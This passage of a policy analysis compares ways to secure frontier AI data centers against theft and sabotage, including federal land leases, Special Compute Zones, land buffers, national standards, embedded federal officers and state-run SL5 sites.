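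The calculation leaves out sabotage, which almost always needs someone or something close to the site. An attack that shut the data center for six months would cost $3 billion, at the same $0.5 billion a month. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year and the federal site halves it, including sabotage adds only $75 million to the benefit over five years. Sabotage would matter more if an attack were much more likely or if the shutdown came during a war.

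The company would bear nearly all of the $4 billion cost, while much of the loss from a theft would fall on other people. It might therefore refuse a federal site even if the site were worth the cost for the country as a whole, unless the government shortened the delay or paid for part of it.

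## Getting similar protection on private land

A private campus can have most of the security benefits of federal land if the developer spends enough and the government is willing to help. For example, the developer can buy the fields around its building, and the FBI could station an officer on the campus as it could at a military base. But the developer would not have the government's legal power over trespassers and drones.

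The main alternative to leasing federal land is to create "Special Compute Zones", which would work on federal or private land. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed these zones in early 2025. In them, the government would help companies get power and permits quickly if the companies agreed to defend their data centers against foreign states.

### How the zones would work

Each zone would have room for a group of connected computers drawing at least 5 gigawatts, several times the capacity of the largest AI data center in November 2026. IFP would choose the zones mainly by how quickly companies could build there. Federal land would qualify, as would areas with nuclear plants, good geothermal resources or coal plants about to close. IFP counted 74 coal plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, due to retire by the end of 2029. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by IFP's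 Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, explains that concentrating on a few regions reduces the number of parties that have to coordinate and lets companies and the government share the cost of power lines.

The security would come from conditions on the companies, along with direct federal help. Under IFP's plan, the government would:

- name contacts in the intelligence agencies to advise builders and operators on theft and sabotage
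- help design the data centers, using the Energy Department's and the Pentagon's experience with secure computing
- carry out test attacks with the most sophisticated methods known
- screen people who work with sensitive hardware or data, and watch for insider threats
- track and guard shipments of equipment, and check devices before they enter the building

In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centers would have to invest in enough security to withstand the most capable attackers. Including the companies that use them matters because an AI company often rents its computers from someone else.

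### The market-failure argument

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that AI companies spend too little on security because of a market failure. If a hostile state steals a model, the developer loses some business, but the public suffers the consequences of how that state uses it. Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that slows down to build strong defenses may fall behind one that doesn't. In a related IFP proposal, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in an AI system to exploit during a war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

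Faster access to power is a good reward for better security because developers care much more about when electricity arrives than about its price. IFP estimates that each chip in a 2024 data center cost about $11,250 a year, including its share of the building, but used only about $550 of electricity. New power lines can take a decade to complete. The Cardinal-Hickory line, described in *Compute in America* (Datta 2025), began public review in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but lawsuits delayed its completion until 2024.

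Suppose that high security added 5%, or $1.9 billion, to the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site, and that each month of delay cost $0.5 billion. The company would then break even if the government got it power about four months sooner.

Most of the permitting help in Trump's July 2025 order is available on private land without any requirement for stronger security, so the government has less left to offer in exchange for it. It could still offer loans, or use the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues.

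IFP also thought the act might let the government override local zoning and skip environmental reviews, though it acknowledged that skipping reviews would break with current practice. These powers could give private sites one of the main practical advantages of federal land, but using them would anger many of the voters who have just backed limits on data centers.

### Why IFP thought Biden's order was too weak

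IFP criticized Executive Order 14141 for lacking a full plan to get permits and equipment faster, for requiring clean power, and for having security terms that were "not yet sufficient" to stop adversaries from stealing important AI technology.

The complaint about security seems fair. The order left a federal agency to choose from existing standards, which IFP argued were a useful baseline but not a complete defense for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, finding that common standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, where security tools can inspect it. During training, huge amounts of data move between machines inside the building, and the usual tools may not be able to keep up.

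IFP had no finished standard to offer instead, which is partly why it wanted agencies to help companies directly. It asked Trump to issue a new order that fixed all three problems. His July order addressed permits and ended the clean-power requirement but dropped the security terms that IFP had wanted to strengthen.

### What other measures can reproduce

The government or a developer could also take several steps without creating special zones. The table shows which benefits of federal land each step would provide.

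| Benefit of federal land | Buying a buffer | Standards for every site | Federal officers on campus | Sensitive work at a government site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over neighbors | Mostly, if they sell | No | No | Yes |
| Standoff distance | Yes | Only if the standard requires it | No | Yes, away from the edge |
| Early warning of spies | No | No | Yes | If an agency provides it |
| Federal trespass law | No | No | No | Usually |
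| Existing bans on drone flights | No | No | No | At some sites |
| Power to disable drones | No | No | No | At some sites |

### Buying a buffer of land

Land is cheap compared with the computers on it. The figures below show the cost of adding a buffer around a square 500-acre campus, assuming land costs $50,000 an acre, the same price assumed for Fort Bliss.

| Distance from center to edge | Extra land | Cost | Share of a $38 billion site |
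|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 490 acres | $24 million | Under 0.1% |
| 2 km | 3,450 acres | $173 million | 0.5% |
| 5 km | 24,200 acres | $1.2 billion | 3.2% |
| 24 km (center of the Idaho site) | 569,000 acres | $28 billion | 75% |

A private developer could therefore afford more standoff distance than the parcels at Oak Ridge or Fort Bliss provide, though far less than a site in the middle of Idaho's reservation would have. The assumed price is high for farmland, but neighbors may ask for even more if they learn that a data center company is buying.

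A bigger problem is that neighbors can refuse to sell. A private developer can't force them to, and a family that keeps its farm could later sell it to a company like MineOne. IFP notes that the Energy Department can take private land under the Atomic Energy Act, but only for the purposes of that act, which are mostly nuclear. That might cover the site of a reactor that powers a data center, but probably not an empty security buffer around the data center.

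A developer could instead pay a neighbor for limited rights. The neighbor might keep farming but agree not to put up towers, and to give the developer the first chance to buy the land if it comes up for sale. This costs less than buying the farm and may cause less resentment, but it protects the site less, because the developer has to notice if someone breaks the agreement and then go to court.

Buying a buffer of land around a data center doesn't close a public road that crosses it or give the owner the federal government's powers over trespassers and drones. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour would cross a two-kilometer buffer in two minutes.

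### Security standards for every site

A national standard could require the same defenses wherever a company trains or runs a frontier model. This would address the race between American developers more directly than the zones would, since no developer could get ahead by skipping the defenses. It would also protect every copy of a model, not only those kept on a reservation.

The federal government doesn't yet seem to have a binding standard of this kind. Private companies can choose whether to follow Guo and Tomlinson's draft. Other work is under way on the parts of a data center it leaves out. NIST's July 2026 workshop included a session on physical and personnel security, and a talk on "AI705", which adapts the intelligence agencies' standard for their most sensitive rooms to frontier data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends saving time by starting with NIST's existing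 controls for high-impact federal systems and adding what AI training needs.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require companies to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. The requirement would not be tied to any particular site. Large developers would also undergo yearly independent audits and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Those reports could show how common theft is.

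OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention physical security. It would also replace state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI has other reasons to support it.

A standard could set a minimum distance between a building and its fence, but it couldn't give the company any power over land outside the fence. It would probably also require a new law, whereas IFP designed its zones around powers the president already has.

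### Federal officers at private campuses

A counterintelligence officer could do much the same work at a private campus as at Savannah River. The federal government already places staff inside private companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, points out that the Pentagon's contract management agency stations people in weapons manufacturers' plants to oversee the work as it happens.

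The November proposal would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on the oversight of big banks and nuclear power plants. These examiners would check whether a company had the right safeguards. Catching spies is a different job, and giving both jobs to one person might be a mistake, because employees may be less open with someone who could report their company for breaking the rules.

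Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Posting five officers at each of 30 campuses would cost $37.5 million a year, assuming $250,000 per officer. That is about 4% of the cost of running a single one-gigawatt site. Finding 150 trained officers would be harder, given staff shortages at the FBI and elsewhere.

Some federal help already reaches private campuses. Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would give the industry access to more federal services and tools.

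### Moving only the most sensitive work

A developer could keep most of its computing on private land and use a small government site for the models a hostile state would most want to steal. Nevo's plan for the Institute for Progress starts with small pilot facilities, operated or funded by the Pentagon or the Energy Department, to run finished models rather than train them. They would handle sensitive government work and could also provide emergency protection for a model that turned out, after training, to be especially important to secure. RAND's SL5 design is for the same kind of work.

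This approach avoids much of the delay, because the developer's main campus doesn't have to wait for a federal lease. If the small site is deep inside a reservation, it also gets the full security benefit of the land.

But a model spends weeks or months on the developer's own machines before it reaches the government site. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training so they can recover from a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that these are also portable copies of the model, so a thief who took a late one might not need the finished version. The developer would also have to delete any copies left elsewhere, and couldn't run the model at its ordinary data centers. The approach therefore suits a few models reserved for government use better than a commercial product with millions of users.

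### The case for sites run by the state

Another view is that no private campus can hold off a determined foreign state, however much land or advice it has, so the government must run the most important sites itself. A private company can't intercept foreign communications, conduct its own federal background investigations or call on an army. OpenAI acknowledges that the government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and secure computing facilities.

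Nevo supports much of this case but doesn't say that only the state can do the job. In the 2025 proposal, Nevo argues that without government support, nobody is likely to build a data center that can both make full use of frontier AI and protect it from the most capable states. After the pilot facilities, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale SL5 sites, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. The Pentagon would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence.

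Under the current leases, by contrast, a private company owns the building and usually hires its own guards, so an argument for state-run sites does not support leasing a parcel beside the fence at Fort Bliss.

Government control also doesn't guarantee good security, as the break-in at Y-12 and the Energy Department's slow progress on insider threats showed. Nevo didn't rule out private sites. The plan includes a study of whether existing commercial data centers could be upgraded to SL5, and its security tools would be available to companies as well as agencies.

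### The case against using public land

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, wants to keep all private data centers off public land. It argues in *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* that the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit, and that it is still uncertain whether data centers can reliably get the resources they need.

If Congress won't ban the projects, AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes strict terms:

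- Public research institutions would own and run the data centers, and couldn't use them for weapons research or other military work.
- Projects that use local resources, such as aquifers or regional power lines, would need state and local approval.
- All power would come from new renewable sources at every hour of the day, with no gas, nuclear or diesel backup.
- Operators would make payments equal to the taxes they avoid by being on public land.
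- They would report to a federal agency every month.

Congress has broad power over federal land and could impose such terms. Those terms would end the current program, because the developers at Paducah and Savannah River plan to burn gas and the Army wants computing for itself. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) also opposes expanding the fossil fuel industry or loosening nuclear rules to supply AI data centers.

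These proposals focus on public benefit and don't address the argument that federal land protects model weights. The public has an interest in preventing theft, so a secure site could benefit the public as well as its tenant. But the institute's objection is stronger if a company can get nearly the same protection on land it buys.

Some members of Congress want a ban too. The 5 Calls campaign page *Ban AI Data Centers on Public Lands* supports a bill by Representative Rashida Tlaib that would permanently bar large AI data centers from all federal land and require the removal of existing ones. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The halt would also block new data centers on private land.

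In May 2025, the Center for a New American Security took the opposite position, urging the Energy Department to keep making land available but to prioritize security when choosing sites (CNAS, 2025). The department's announcements since then give little sign that it has prioritized security.

### What AI companies have asked for and done

In a 2025 paper, *Build AI in America*, Anthropic asked the government to lease Pentagon and Energy Department land for data centers. Its stated reason was to avoid state and local zoning. In the AI policy recommendations it sent the White House that March, Anthropic (2025) addressed security by asking for classified communication channels with the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new standards for AI infrastructure. The government could provide all three to a company on private land.

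The leading developers have so far built mainly on private land, and none seems to have been publicly named as a customer at Savannah River, Paducah, Fort Bliss or Dugway. Companies may be negotiating in private, and some may rent space once the buildings are ready.

Private developers can also get plenty of commercial advice. *Data Center Security* (2026), an October alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says they can reduce the risk from foreign adversaries through practical steps at every stage of a project. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such advice.

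It is less clear how much the companies will do without a legal requirement. According to Nevo's 2025 proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for its most dangerous models. Both companies may have raised their standards since, and OpenAI now supports legal requirements.

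The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to give American AI companies the option of reaching Security Level 5 (SL5). The task force, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, says current best practices fall short of that level. It expects that, without a change of course, AI will start automating AI research before companies have SL5 defenses.
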